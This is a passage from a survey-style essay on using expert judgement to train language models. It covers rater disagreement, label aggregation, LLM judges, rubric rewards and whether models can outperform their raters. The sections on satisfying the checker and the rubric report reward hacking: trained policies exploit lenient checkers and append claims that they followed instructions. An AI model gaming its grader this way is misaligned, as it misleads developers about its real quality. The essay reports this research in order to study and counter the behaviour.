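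The ICC overstates the problem for RLHF in one respect. It counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, but strictness cancels out when one person compares two answers. If C had scored every answer a point lower than A, the two would have ranked the answers identically. On boundaries, however, C gave so many 2s that about 85% of randomly chosen pairs would have tied, so C's scores could hardly have matched A's preferences. The study collected no comparisons, so we don't know how much the raters would have agreed on them.

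The harm scores are also hard to interpret. Jafari and colleagues say in their methods that 5 is the best score on every quality, but in their results they treat a high harm score as more harm. Rater C averaged above 4.7 on both harm scales. This could mean that C considered the answers very dangerous, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere, or that C considered them nearly harmless. Scores that bunch near one end of the scale also lower the ICC, because the answers then differ little from one another.

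### What averaged labels teach a model

Developers usually deal with disagreement by averaging or pooling labels. If the three psychiatrists are typical, a large enough panel would produce stable averages, meaning that a second panel of the same size would give much the same scores. The same formulas give an ICC of 0.525 for the average of three raters. Reaching 0.75 overall would take nine psychiatrists, and reaching it for boundaries would take 32. But if A gives an answer a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average of 3 rates the answer as mediocre, although neither of them thinks it is.

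Pooling comparisons from experts who disagree can produce a model that almost never writes the answer the minority prefers. Suppose two of three psychiatrists prefer a warm answer with a referral 90% of the time, and the third prefers an answer with an explicit disclaimer 90% of the time. The pooled labels favour the warm answer 63% of the time, which gives it a reward gap of about 0.55 in the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 0.1, the exact solution of the training objective multiplies the odds of the warm answer by about 236. Replacing one of the two psychiatrists who prefer the warm answer could reverse the result, and Jafari and colleagues accordingly call aggregation a policy choice. If the experts split evenly, the reward gap is zero and the odds between the two answers stay as they were in the starting model.

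They suggest that experts state their clinical approach before they begin, so that developers can separate the labels by approach and choose among them deliberately. A crisis hotline could give more weight to raters whose approach fits a crisis. Developers of a general chatbot can't do this, because they don't know whether the next user will be in danger or merely curious. They also suggest that a model behave more cautiously, or pass the case to a person, where experts disagree.

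It is unclear how widely the result applies. Three psychiatrists are too few to represent the profession, and the team chose these three partly for their different specialties and theoretical orientations, which probably increased disagreement. All had trained in the United States. They rated single replies to invented prompts, without the history a psychiatrist would normally have. Each rated each answer once, so the study can't show how often a psychiatrist would disagree with their own earlier score. Jafari and colleagues describe the result as an existence proof and call for replication with other panels.

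### Where experts agree better

Psychiatrists agree more on some diagnoses than on others. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which agreement between clinicians ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

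Legal raters agreed with one another fairly well by comparison. If chance agreement is 50%, the 79% to 84% agreement on Huang and colleagues' Chinese law benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58 to 0.68, and the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors corresponds to 0.46. Kappa and the ICC are not interchangeable, but the legal annotators clearly agreed more than the psychiatrists did. They worked from written rubrics, and many of their questions depended on the text of a statute.

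Clearer instructions can help too, as they did for the annotators of Multimodal RewardBench, a 2025 test for models that judge answers about images. Instructions could have removed most of the disagreement over boundaries. If the scale had defined a 4 as "states that it is an AI", A and C would only have had to check for that statement, but somebody would still have had to decide whether good answers contain it. Higher agreement then shows that raters applied the same standard, which is valuable for training a reward model, but it doesn't show that the standard is right.

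The dosing question is closer to the legal end. Pharmacists can look up how the body clears a drug, and a blood test will later show whether the dose was too high. They may still disagree about how far to cut the dose for a patient with a dangerous infection, because that depends on how they weigh undertreatment against toxicity.

### Choosing the right rater

Averaging has another weakness, which is that it gives a competent rater and an incompetent one the same influence. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, studied what RLHF loses by this when each rater is competent on only part of a task. They gave each rater a competence c that varies with the pair being compared:

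P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(c · (r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward gap multiplied by c, the rater's competence. If the better answer's reward is 1 point higher, a rater with c = 3 picks it 95% of the time and a rater with c = 0.1 picks it 52% of the time. Competence is never negative, so an ignorant rater in this model may guess but won't consistently pick the worse answer.

The experiments used two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk. There were four simulated raters, each competent in one region of the task. The table gives the average final reward over five runs.

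| How the algorithm chose raters and comparisons | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random rater | 396 | 259 |
| Most competent rater | 756 | 890 |
| Most competent rater, similar pairs | 580 | 950 |
| Most competent rater, similar and informative pairs | 794 | 939 |

Choosing the most competent rater made a large difference in the walking task. In pole balancing, the runs varied so much that the gain from 396 to 756 could be due to chance. Both results show only what a developer could gain by knowing who is competent at what, because the algorithm read each rater's competence directly from the simulation. Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that nobody can read a person's competence directly, and their preliminary attempts suggested that estimating it would be challenging.

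Some pairs fell outside every rater's competence. In medicine, this could happen when comparing a drug regimen with an operation, since a pharmacist can judge the first and a surgeon the second. The algorithm avoided such pairs by comparing similar behaviours. On its own, this reduced performance on pole balancing, possibly because similar pairs gave the reward model little information. It worked better when the algorithm also selected pairs on which its reward models made conflicting predictions. In the medical example, avoiding the comparison would prevent a bad label, but the reward model would get no information on whether to operate.

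### Estimating competence from the labels

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate competence during training with nothing more than a record of who gave each label. Their method applies to supervised fine-tuning on questions with a fixed set of K possible labels, such as multiple-choice answers. It gives each rater i an expertise e_i between 0 and 1 and assumes that

P(label y from rater i) = e_i · P_model(y) + (1 − e_i)/K

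Each rater i has an expertise value e_i, which is the probability that the rater gives the label the model would predict. Otherwise, the rater guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and all the expertise values together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

The formula has two consequences. First, a label from a rater with low estimated expertise has little effect on the model. If there are four options and the model gives the rater's label a probability of 0.1, the label has 78% of its normal effect when the rater's expertise is 0.9, and about 4% when it is 0.1. Second, a rater's estimated expertise rises whenever the model gives their label a higher probability than random guessing would. The method therefore treats agreement with the model as evidence of competence, while the model is still learning from the raters.

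In simulations, this circular process usually ranked the raters correctly by expertise. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three raters on five multiple-choice tests, with one label per question. One rater was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. The largest model, with 780 million parameters, averaged 64.4% accuracy with their method and 47.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. When all labels were correct, it reached 70.7%. The method always ranked the three raters in the right order. With five or ten raters, the order was sometimes slightly off, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 1.00.

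The team then tested the method on real labels from crowd workers, who had marked Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or toxic and movie reviews as positive or negative. The team trained on labels from the workers who agreed most and least with the known answers, which creates the wide spread in quality that suits the method. The method beat the best alternative by 0.7 to 7.7 percentage points, but it made almost no difference on a set labelled by trained raters of similar quality. It may also make little difference with experts recruited to the same standard.

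### When most raters, or all of them, are wrong

One of the five simulated tests, PIQA, offers only two answers to each question, so the two poor raters usually chose the same wrong answer, much like the group that prefers answer B. The largest model scored 26.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, far below chance, and 76.5% with REALM, close to the 77.8% possible with correct labels.

This seems to contradict the earlier argument that labels alone can't show whether a majority is right or reliably wrong. The likely explanation is that the starting model, Flan-T5, already knew something about everyday physical tasks, which PIQA tests. Early in training it would have agreed more often with the good rater, whose expertise value would then have risen first. With a mid-sized model, accuracy was about 66% when the expertise values could change quickly and about 40% when they changed slowly, because the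 model had learned the majority's errors before they adjusted. If neither the model nor most raters know that the kidneys clear a drug, nothing would raise the expertise value of the one pharmacist who does.

Every main simulation included a rater who was right 90% of the time. The formula suggests that if all the raters guessed at random, their estimated expertise would fall towards zero, their labels would lose their influence, and the model would stay roughly as it was. That would be a good result, because the developer could see that the labels were worthless. But if all the raters shared a mistake, the model would learn to predict it and give their labels high probability, so the method would rate them as experts.

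REALM could also misjudge the expertise of three competent psychiatrists. Rater C gave 92% of answers a 2 for boundaries, so a model could predict nearly all of C's scores by always choosing 2. REALM would probably rate C the most expert of the three on boundaries, even though C distinguished among very few of the answers.

Applying the method to RLHF adds further difficulties. A comparison has only two possible labels, and on PIQA, which also has two, the good rater's estimated expertise was only 0.28 instead of 0.9. The method also gives each rater a single expertise value for a whole task, so it would not detect that a doctor who is right about most drugs is wrong about the few that the kidneys clear. Ghiasvand and colleagues propose letting expertise vary with the question but have not tested this, and their method does not yet cover free-text answers.

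### Language models in place of experts

A language model can judge 10,000 pairs overnight for a small fraction of what experts charge, but early tests in specialist fields were discouraging. In studies from 2024 and 2025, Tseng, Chen and colleagues had models annotate texts in finance, law and biomedicine. In the later study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, asking models to reason step by step improved results only marginally or made them worse, and models trained to reason at length were not significantly better in most settings. When several models discussed their labels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, even when another model had the right answer.

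*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with specialists. The model's overall preference matched the experts' in 68% of cases in dietetics and 64% in mental health, where random choice would match in about half. Jafari and colleagues' results make the mental health figure hard to interpret, because a judge can't agree closely with experts who don't agree with one another.

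Models have improved a great deal since the older studies, which are now a poor guide to what current models can do on well-defined specialist questions. On Huang and colleagues' legal benchmark, the best model judge picked the better answer slightly more often than human annotators agreed with one another. Part of that high score may reflect the labels, which people checked but did not produce from scratch. On Geng and colleagues' medical benchmark, GPT-5 correctly judged over 90% of pairs about accuracy and completeness.

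Substituting models for expert raters is still risky on the medical benchmark's safety pairs, where GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were right only about four times in five. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. But models learn from much of the same text, and if they share a gap in knowledge, the vote stays near 80%. If one model labels the whole dataset, any gap in its knowledge affects every pair that depends on that knowledge.

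Qwen3-8B's improvement on the legal pairs when given reference answers suggests that models need less knowledge of their own when an expert supplies it. A lawyer could write one reference answer and a model could then judge hundreds of attempts against it, so the lawyer would spend time on the work the model can't do.

Developers can also divide the labeling between models and experts. Suppose models judge 10,000 pairs and experts label the 1,000 on which the models disagree. At the rates used above, the experts' share costs $37,500 instead of $375,000. This catches errors that only some of the models make, but to find errors they all make, experts must also check some pairs on which the models agree. A random sample of 200 such pairs would cost $7,500 and estimate the models' accuracy on them to within about six percentage points. The sample could easily contain no questions about kidney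 function, so the developer would have to sample those deliberately.

A model judge would produce consistent labels for the psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries. Its labels would match C's if it were told to require an explicit statement that the answer came from an AI, and A's if it were told to accept a referral. Whoever wrote the judge's instructions would be settling a question that divides the experts.

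## Comparisons and rubrics as records of expert judgement

A senior lawyer can often tell within minutes which of two briefs is stronger but may struggle to list the reasons. A pharmacist may feel uneasy about a dose before working out why. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words.

Developers can record an expert's judgement as a comparison or as a rubric. A comparison records which response the expert preferred overall. Anything the expert noticed can affect that preference, including things they couldn't name, but the comparison doesn't include the reasons. A rubric lists reasons as weighted criteria, but it leaves out any that its author didn't foresee.

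Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, review research on how teachers mark students' work. Rubrics hold markers to the same standards and show how a score was reached. They can also miss qualities such as persuasiveness, which experienced markers recognise but find hard to specify. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) makes the opposite argument for clinical work. The models it tested met 87.5% to 100% of criteria on format and style but only 28.5% to 44.8% of criteria on reasoning and safety. A rater comparing several fluent clinical notes would probably overlook anything missing from all of them, though the study collected no comparisons to test this.

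### Turning a rubric into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the usual method. Each prompt has its own criteria, and a language model checks whether an answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ_j w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. GRPO or a similar algorithm then trains the policy on this reward.

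Here is an invented rubric for the dosing question, scored with and without a criterion about the kidneys:

| Criterion | Weight | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (vague) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific dose | 5 | no | yes | no |
| Gives a reason for the dose | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Advises checking the drug's level in the blood | 2 | yes | no | no |
| **Score on these three** | | **0.50** | **0.80** | **0** |
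| Lowers the dose for poor kidney function | 5 | yes | no | no |
| **Score on all four** | | **0.67** | **0.53** | **0** |

With three criteria, B scores higher, and at β = 0.1 the exact solution of the training objective multiplies B's odds over A by about 20. Adding the fourth criterion reverses the order and multiplies A's odds over B by about 3.8. As with a lawyer's reference answer, the expert supplies the knowledge once, and the checking model only has to check whether each answer lowers the dose. The weight also matters, because B would still score higher if the kidney criterion had a weight of 2.

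A rubric from Gunjal and colleagues' training data has a similar weakness. It is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. With the weights used in training, an answer that recommended all 780 could still earn 51% of the available score, through credit for the formula, the arithmetic, the patient's data and a remark about severity.

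### JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues compared rubrics and pairwise preferences directly. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private test set made by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks included drafting counter-arguments to a brief and checking a contract for terms that a change of ownership would trigger. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task. The researchers recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience, who gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

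Yang and colleagues needed a standard of quality that didn't depend on either method, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", by changing how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance the prompt asked for. They then tested which method ranked the levels in the intended order. Court results would have been unsuitable as the standard because a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

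| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the order matches exactly, and 0 means there is no relation. The researchers calculated it for each task after pooling all the lawyers' judgements, which explains how comparisons could score 0.908 when single comparisons were right only 66.9% of the time. Each pair of levels on a task received about 17 comparisons, and if their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores gives a steadier estimate of what the rubric measures, but that may not be what the prompts changed.

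That is the main reason to be cautious about the 0.150. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences between levels realistic, but the intended order still came from the prompts, not from a check of the legal content. Asking for more nuance may have little effect on whether an answer finds the right clause. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, the scores tied about three-quarters of the time. The rubrics may have been poor, or may have measured things that barely differed between the levels.

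Length may explain much of the result for comparisons, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the weaker answer in 300 pairs with a new version longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers judged their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed, length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 percentage points above chance, or about two-thirds. The excellent answer would then win 57% of the time at equal length. Some of the extra length may have been useful analysis, so the effect of length isn't necessarily all bias, but 57% is a much smaller advantage than 0.908 suggests.

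The study also provides little direct evidence that comparisons capture tacit knowledge. If they did, the most experienced lawyers should gain the most from using them, but the advantage of comparisons in single judgements was smallest among the most senior lawyers. Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing between two answers may simply be easier than scoring one. They trained no models, so whether comparisons or rubrics make the better reward for legal work remains open.

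### What rubrics add to training

Gunjal and colleagues did train models, in medicine and science. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| One overall score from a judge model | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
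| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A model-written rubric did about as well as one written by physicians, but only when the model had a good reference answer to work from. The expertise probably came from the reference answer, and the rubric made that expertise easier for a small judge model to apply. In these runs the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up scores for separate criteria.

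HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so it favours models trained on rubrics. Better evidence comes from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where training on rubrics beat training on the judge model's overall score, given without a rubric, by up to 7% in relative terms. None of the baselines was a reward model trained on experts' comparisons, so these results don't show whether rubrics beat RLHF with good raters.

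Rubrics can also supply the kind of partial credit that helped small models learn a new programming language. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), sparse rewards gave a useful training signal in only about 6.5% of GRPO groups. A denser reward solved this sparsity problem but didn't improve the search results the model was learning to find. Adding a rubric distilled from specialists' knowledge improved the results, and the gains held on three measures that didn't involve the training judge.

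### Writing rubrics without an expert for every prompt

Since a reference answer helps so much, a developer might look up the facts instead of paying an expert for each answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B search trusted medical sites, extract facts and turn them into criteria. On 254 HealthBench conversations, the resulting rubrics covered 50.2% of the physicians' requirements. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without searching covered 40.8%, and rubrics that the same Llama model wrote directly covered 6.3%.

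Coverage fell by 14.6 points without the step that worked out what the user needed, such as missing information to ask for, but by only 0.4 points without the step that broke the retrieved evidence into separate facts. Half of the physicians' requirements were still absent from the generated rubrics, and only 29% of the generated requirements matched something in the physicians' rubrics. The rest may have been useful additions or irrelevant.

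The researchers tested these rubrics as a guide for revising answers, not as a training reward. Revising with them raised the average score from 59.0% to 68.2%. The score was 64.4% when the model criticised its own answer without a rubric and 74.1% with the physicians' rubrics.

Other tests give mixed results on how far developers can rely on generated rubrics. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people chose the better answer 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics from Gemini. *ClinAlign* (2026) reports better policies when physicians edited the draft rubrics before training. But in *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three financial analysts who didn't know the source of each rubric all preferred generated rubrics to expert-written ones across 45 queries. Some of the expert rubrics contained confirmed errors. The system that generated the rubrics used expert guidance,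 so its success doesn't show that experts are unnecessary.

### Satisfying the checker

During training, a model can learn to exploit flaws in both the checking model and the list of criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three leading models recheck the results.

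At intervals during training, they looked at the criteria that the checker newly marked as met. With the weak checker in medicine, the share of these judgements that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger checker, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both checkers made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, or gave credit for mentioning a topic when the criterion asked for a specific claim. In the dosing case, such a checker might accept answer C's remark about kidney disease as an adjustment to the dose.

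Even an explicit criterion may not prevent a grading error. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a rubric required an answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. GPT-4o-mini gave a high rating to an answer that argued overriding the refusal could be justified. Policies can also learn to add assurances aimed at the grader. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), one trained policy ended 133 of 541 answers with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these included a claim that the answer had followed the instructions. The same policy broke 63% of the instructions about capital letters.

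Checkers are inconsistent as well. Suppose one passes a vague criterion half the time, whatever the answer says. With one check per answer, half the answers in a group earn the points by luck, and training reinforces them. *RAR^2* (2026) proposes checking each answer K times. If repeated verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of φ, the reliability of their average is

ρ_K = K · φ / (1 + (K − 1) · φ)

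When φ is 0.2, a single verdict has a reliability of 0.2, and the average of five verdicts has a reliability of 0.56. The method drops criteria whose reliability is probably below one half, though developers can exempt important ones. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 46.2% to 49.7%.

A checker can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When the researchers made the checker more stable by having it always choose its most likely next word, its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics increased judge models' agreement with each other but not with people.

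### Satisfying the rubric

A perfect checker would still reward only what the rubric lists. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger checker. The models chose the later answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the earlier ones on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

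This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while under 9% rewarded it for being correct when checked independently or for leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is far easier than listing every way it could mislead. Gunjal and colleagues had the same difficulty, since removing their model-written criteria about likely errors made no difference to the score. These patterns don't prove the cause, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once per setting.

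*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a more specific explanation, that adding up criteria lets easy points make up for a missed decision. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and evaluated it on HealthBench. Its score on the detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

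The incentive to name concrete items without analysing them was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, adding one such item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% didn't restore the lost score, so length wasn't the main cause of the drop.

About a third of the loss was recovered by grouping the same criteria and giving an answer a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. If the dosing rubric grouped the reason for the dose with the kidney adjustment, B would lose the 3 points it earned for giving a plausible reason and drop from 0.53 to 0.33, while A would stay at 0.67. The full method also added conditions that cancel a group's points, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained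 model's 54.1, but scored higher on the detailed rubrics.

Models judged the answers in both studies. Physicians wrote the separate criteria in the second study, but no clinician read the answers, so there is only indirect evidence that experts would find answers worse after rubric training. The judge models also disagreed about how much worse the answers became. When judging without a rubric, one preferred the untrained medical model in about two-thirds of pairs and another did in 94%. On writing tasks, both preferred the trained models.

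Clinicians did read the answers in *ResidencyRL* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning in simulated consultations. They preferred the trained model to the original in 87.6% of 97 cases and rated its management plans at least as safe in 96.9%. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve open-ended clinical work in the judgement of clinicians. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a rubric reward, so it doesn't contradict the other two studies.

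### Rewarding a model for declining to answer

A rubric can also reward an answer for what it doesn't claim. Franzone and colleagues did this by turning a short list of criteria into comparisons for legal reward models that cover grounding and abstention. They started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in Victoria, each with a passage that supports the answer. For each question, they made six sets of ten passages. Three sets included the supporting passage, and three excluded it and anything else on the same topic. Four language models then answered from each set.

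If the supporting passage was missing, the preferred answer was the one that declined. If it was present, the criteria were, in order, attempting an answer, faithfulness to the passages, legal correctness and completeness. The first criterion on which two answers differed decided the comparison, so extra detail couldn't make up for an invented claim, as it can under a weighted sum. Discarding ties left 1,220 comparisons.

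Length was also a problem in this training data, because a refusal is usually much shorter than an answer. A reward model can learn to prefer short text without learning to recognise when evidence is missing. Training Ministral-8B on the original legal comparisons raised its accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. After the researchers rewrote refusals and poor answers to match the length of good ones, the same kind of training raised accuracy to 81.8%, and adding general comparisons about using evidence raised it to 84.9%. Some of that gain may come from the model recognising the wording of the rewritten refusals.

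Results were more modest on tests of American law, which the researchers had not rewritten in this way. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, the original model chose "yes" almost every time. After training, it was right on 60.7% of questions where the answer was yes and 74.2% where it was no. On bar exam questions, which need more legal reasoning, accuracy rose by 4.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

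No legal expert validated the language models' labels, and Franzone and colleagues didn't test whether a policy trained on these rewards writes better answers. The preference rule suits a legal research tool, where a confident answer without a source can do harm. It works badly for tacit knowledge, because it ranks declining above any answer the passages don't support, even a correct one. A pharmacist's unwritten reason for departing from a drug's label would never appear in a passage, so a model trained this way would learn to decline the cases where that judgement matters most.

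## Whether a model can outperform the people who rate it

Expert raters, reference answers and rubrics all improve the judgements that a model learns from. But if raters would reject the best treatment, recording their judgements more faithfully only trains the model to avoid it. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped to found modern reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that this limits any system that learns from human ratings, because relying on people's advance judgements "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". According to the blog post *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver made the wider argument again in April 2026, telling WIRED that dependence on human data limits language models.

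### The ceiling argument

The argument has three premises:

- The reward is a rater's opinion of an answer, formed before anyone sees what happens when someone acts on it.
- On some problems, raters score a better strategy below a worse one.
- Training finds only what the reward favours, so it never finds the better strategy.

Silver and Sutton call an opinion prejudgement when it is formed without seeing the result, as when an expert reads a cake recipe and predicts how the cake will taste. Human feedback can also describe a result, as when someone eats the cake and reports on the taste. In specialist work with language models, however, feedback is usually prejudgement, because raters see only the text.

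It is hard to deny that raters undervalue some better strategies, since experts in every profession have changed their minds about something. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms. No panel of experts from that time would have corrected it. The example shows that a whole field can share a mistake, but not how many of today's specialist questions are subject to such mistakes.

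The third premise fits the exact solution of the training objective, which lowers the odds of an answer relative to any answer with a higher reward. But a reward model pools many people's choices and scores answers that nobody has judged, so its ranking can differ from any one rater's.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that a model can't learn strategies its raters would reject. Raters may approve of many strategies they couldn't carry out themselves.

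### Recognising what you can't do

Suppose a doctor would write the best plan for a certain kind of case one time in ten, but picks it over a worse plan 70% of the time. The starting model also writes it one time in ten, and doctors like this one supply all the comparisons. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective has the trained model writing the best plan 99.8% of the time. The trained model is then better than the doctors at both writing plans and choosing between them, without having any information that they lacked.

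The standard example of a model outperforming its raters is a simulated backflip. Christiano and colleagues had no practical way to demonstrate one with a simulated robot called Hopper, whose body is nothing like a person's, but they could tell a good flip from a bad one. OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but the result was less elegant than the flip learned from under an hour of human comparisons. With 800 comparisons, another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg.

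*Preference Transformer* (2023) describes Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learning a double backflip from 300 human comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed, because a double backflip depends on how many rotations came before. Success therefore required a reward model that could represent what the rater was looking at, as well as a rater who could recognise the behaviour. For a treatment plan, that could mean representing several days of linked decisions.

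The backflip example is a weaker answer to Silver and Sutton than it seems. The researchers who gave the feedback saw how the robot landed in each clip, so they were closer to the person eating the cake than to the expert reading the recipe.

In the Atari game Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, although it eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning when a program compared clips using the true score. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips confused the human raters.

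Experts can judge the quality of some specialist answers by reading them. A mathematician can follow a proof they couldn't have found, and a lawyer can check that a cited case supports the sentence it follows. Advice to halve a drug dose is different, because its wording doesn't show whether it is right. The clinicians in *ResidencyRL* mostly preferred the trained model's consultations, but that doesn't show that the model outperformed clinicians.

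### Averaging out independent mistakes

Pooling raters' choices weakens the premise that they undervalue the better strategy. Each rater may undervalue it on some problems, but if raters make this mistake on different problems, the group may not.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained three 50-million-parameter models to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess, without giving them a board or the rules. The first model learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

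The result depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely option. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the rest split evenly among six worse moves. A model that copies these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move nearly every time because, as in a vote, the move with 40% wins over moves with 10% each.

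Zhang and colleagues prove that copying the proportions can't beat the best player when all players contribute equally to every kind of position. With k players, the model's probability for move y in position x is then

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · Σ_i f_i(y|x)

where f_i is player i's own distribution. The model's expected reward is the average of the players' rewards, and an average is never above its highest member. A lower temperature removes this limit.

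At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The gain came mostly from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, presumably those where individual players blunder.

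The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that these players' moves were less varied in the common positions they could measure. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player is not just a 2000-rated player with slips. If so, 1500-rated players consistently miss something that 2000-rated players see, and combining their votes can't supply it. Zhang and colleagues say that their results give no evidence of new solutions beyond what a human expert could devise.

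These models learned by imitating moves, without a reward. RLHF can get a similar effect from comparisons, since a small β concentrates the policy on the answers that most raters prefer. Both methods need people's errors not to be widely shared. If 45% of the players in the example made the same blunder, the low-temperature model would make it every time. Similarly, a model trained with RLHF repeats a mistaken belief about dosing if most raters share it.

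### Specialists who know different things

A group can also beat its members if each knows a different part of the subject. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished this from averaging. They built a set of linked facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated expert some correct facts and some false ones, and trained small language models on what the experts wrote.

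When errors were independent, voting among 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts let the model answer over 80% of questions correctly. But Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, so they also tried experts who knew particular topics and wrote mostly about those. With enough of these experts, the model could reach near-perfect accuracy even when each knew just 1% of the facts.

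For two experts a and b, the model can beat both only if

E[(r_x(a) − r_x(b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here r_x(a) is how well expert a does on question x, and g(a|x) is the chance that an answer to that question in the data came from expert a. The condition requires that the experts who do better on a question tend to be the ones who answer it.

People must keep more strictly to the subjects they know when those who share a wrong belief far outnumber those who know the right answer. In Abreu and colleagues' model, an expert who is right about a topic with probability s writes down a fact on it with probability αs + (1 − α), so a higher α means that people write less about topics they don't know. Suppose 20 pharmacists know the right dose of a drug and 1,000 other people share a wrong belief about it. At α = 0.95, all 20 pharmacists write down the right dose, but about 50 of the others write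 down the wrong one, which wins the vote. The pharmacists win only if α is above 0.98.

Text on the web partly meets this condition, because pharmacists write more about doses than most people do. Ordinary comparison data doesn't, because raters judge whatever prompts the platform gives them. A developer can create the condition by sending dosing questions only to pharmacists, but must first be able to recognize those questions and know who is competent to answer them.

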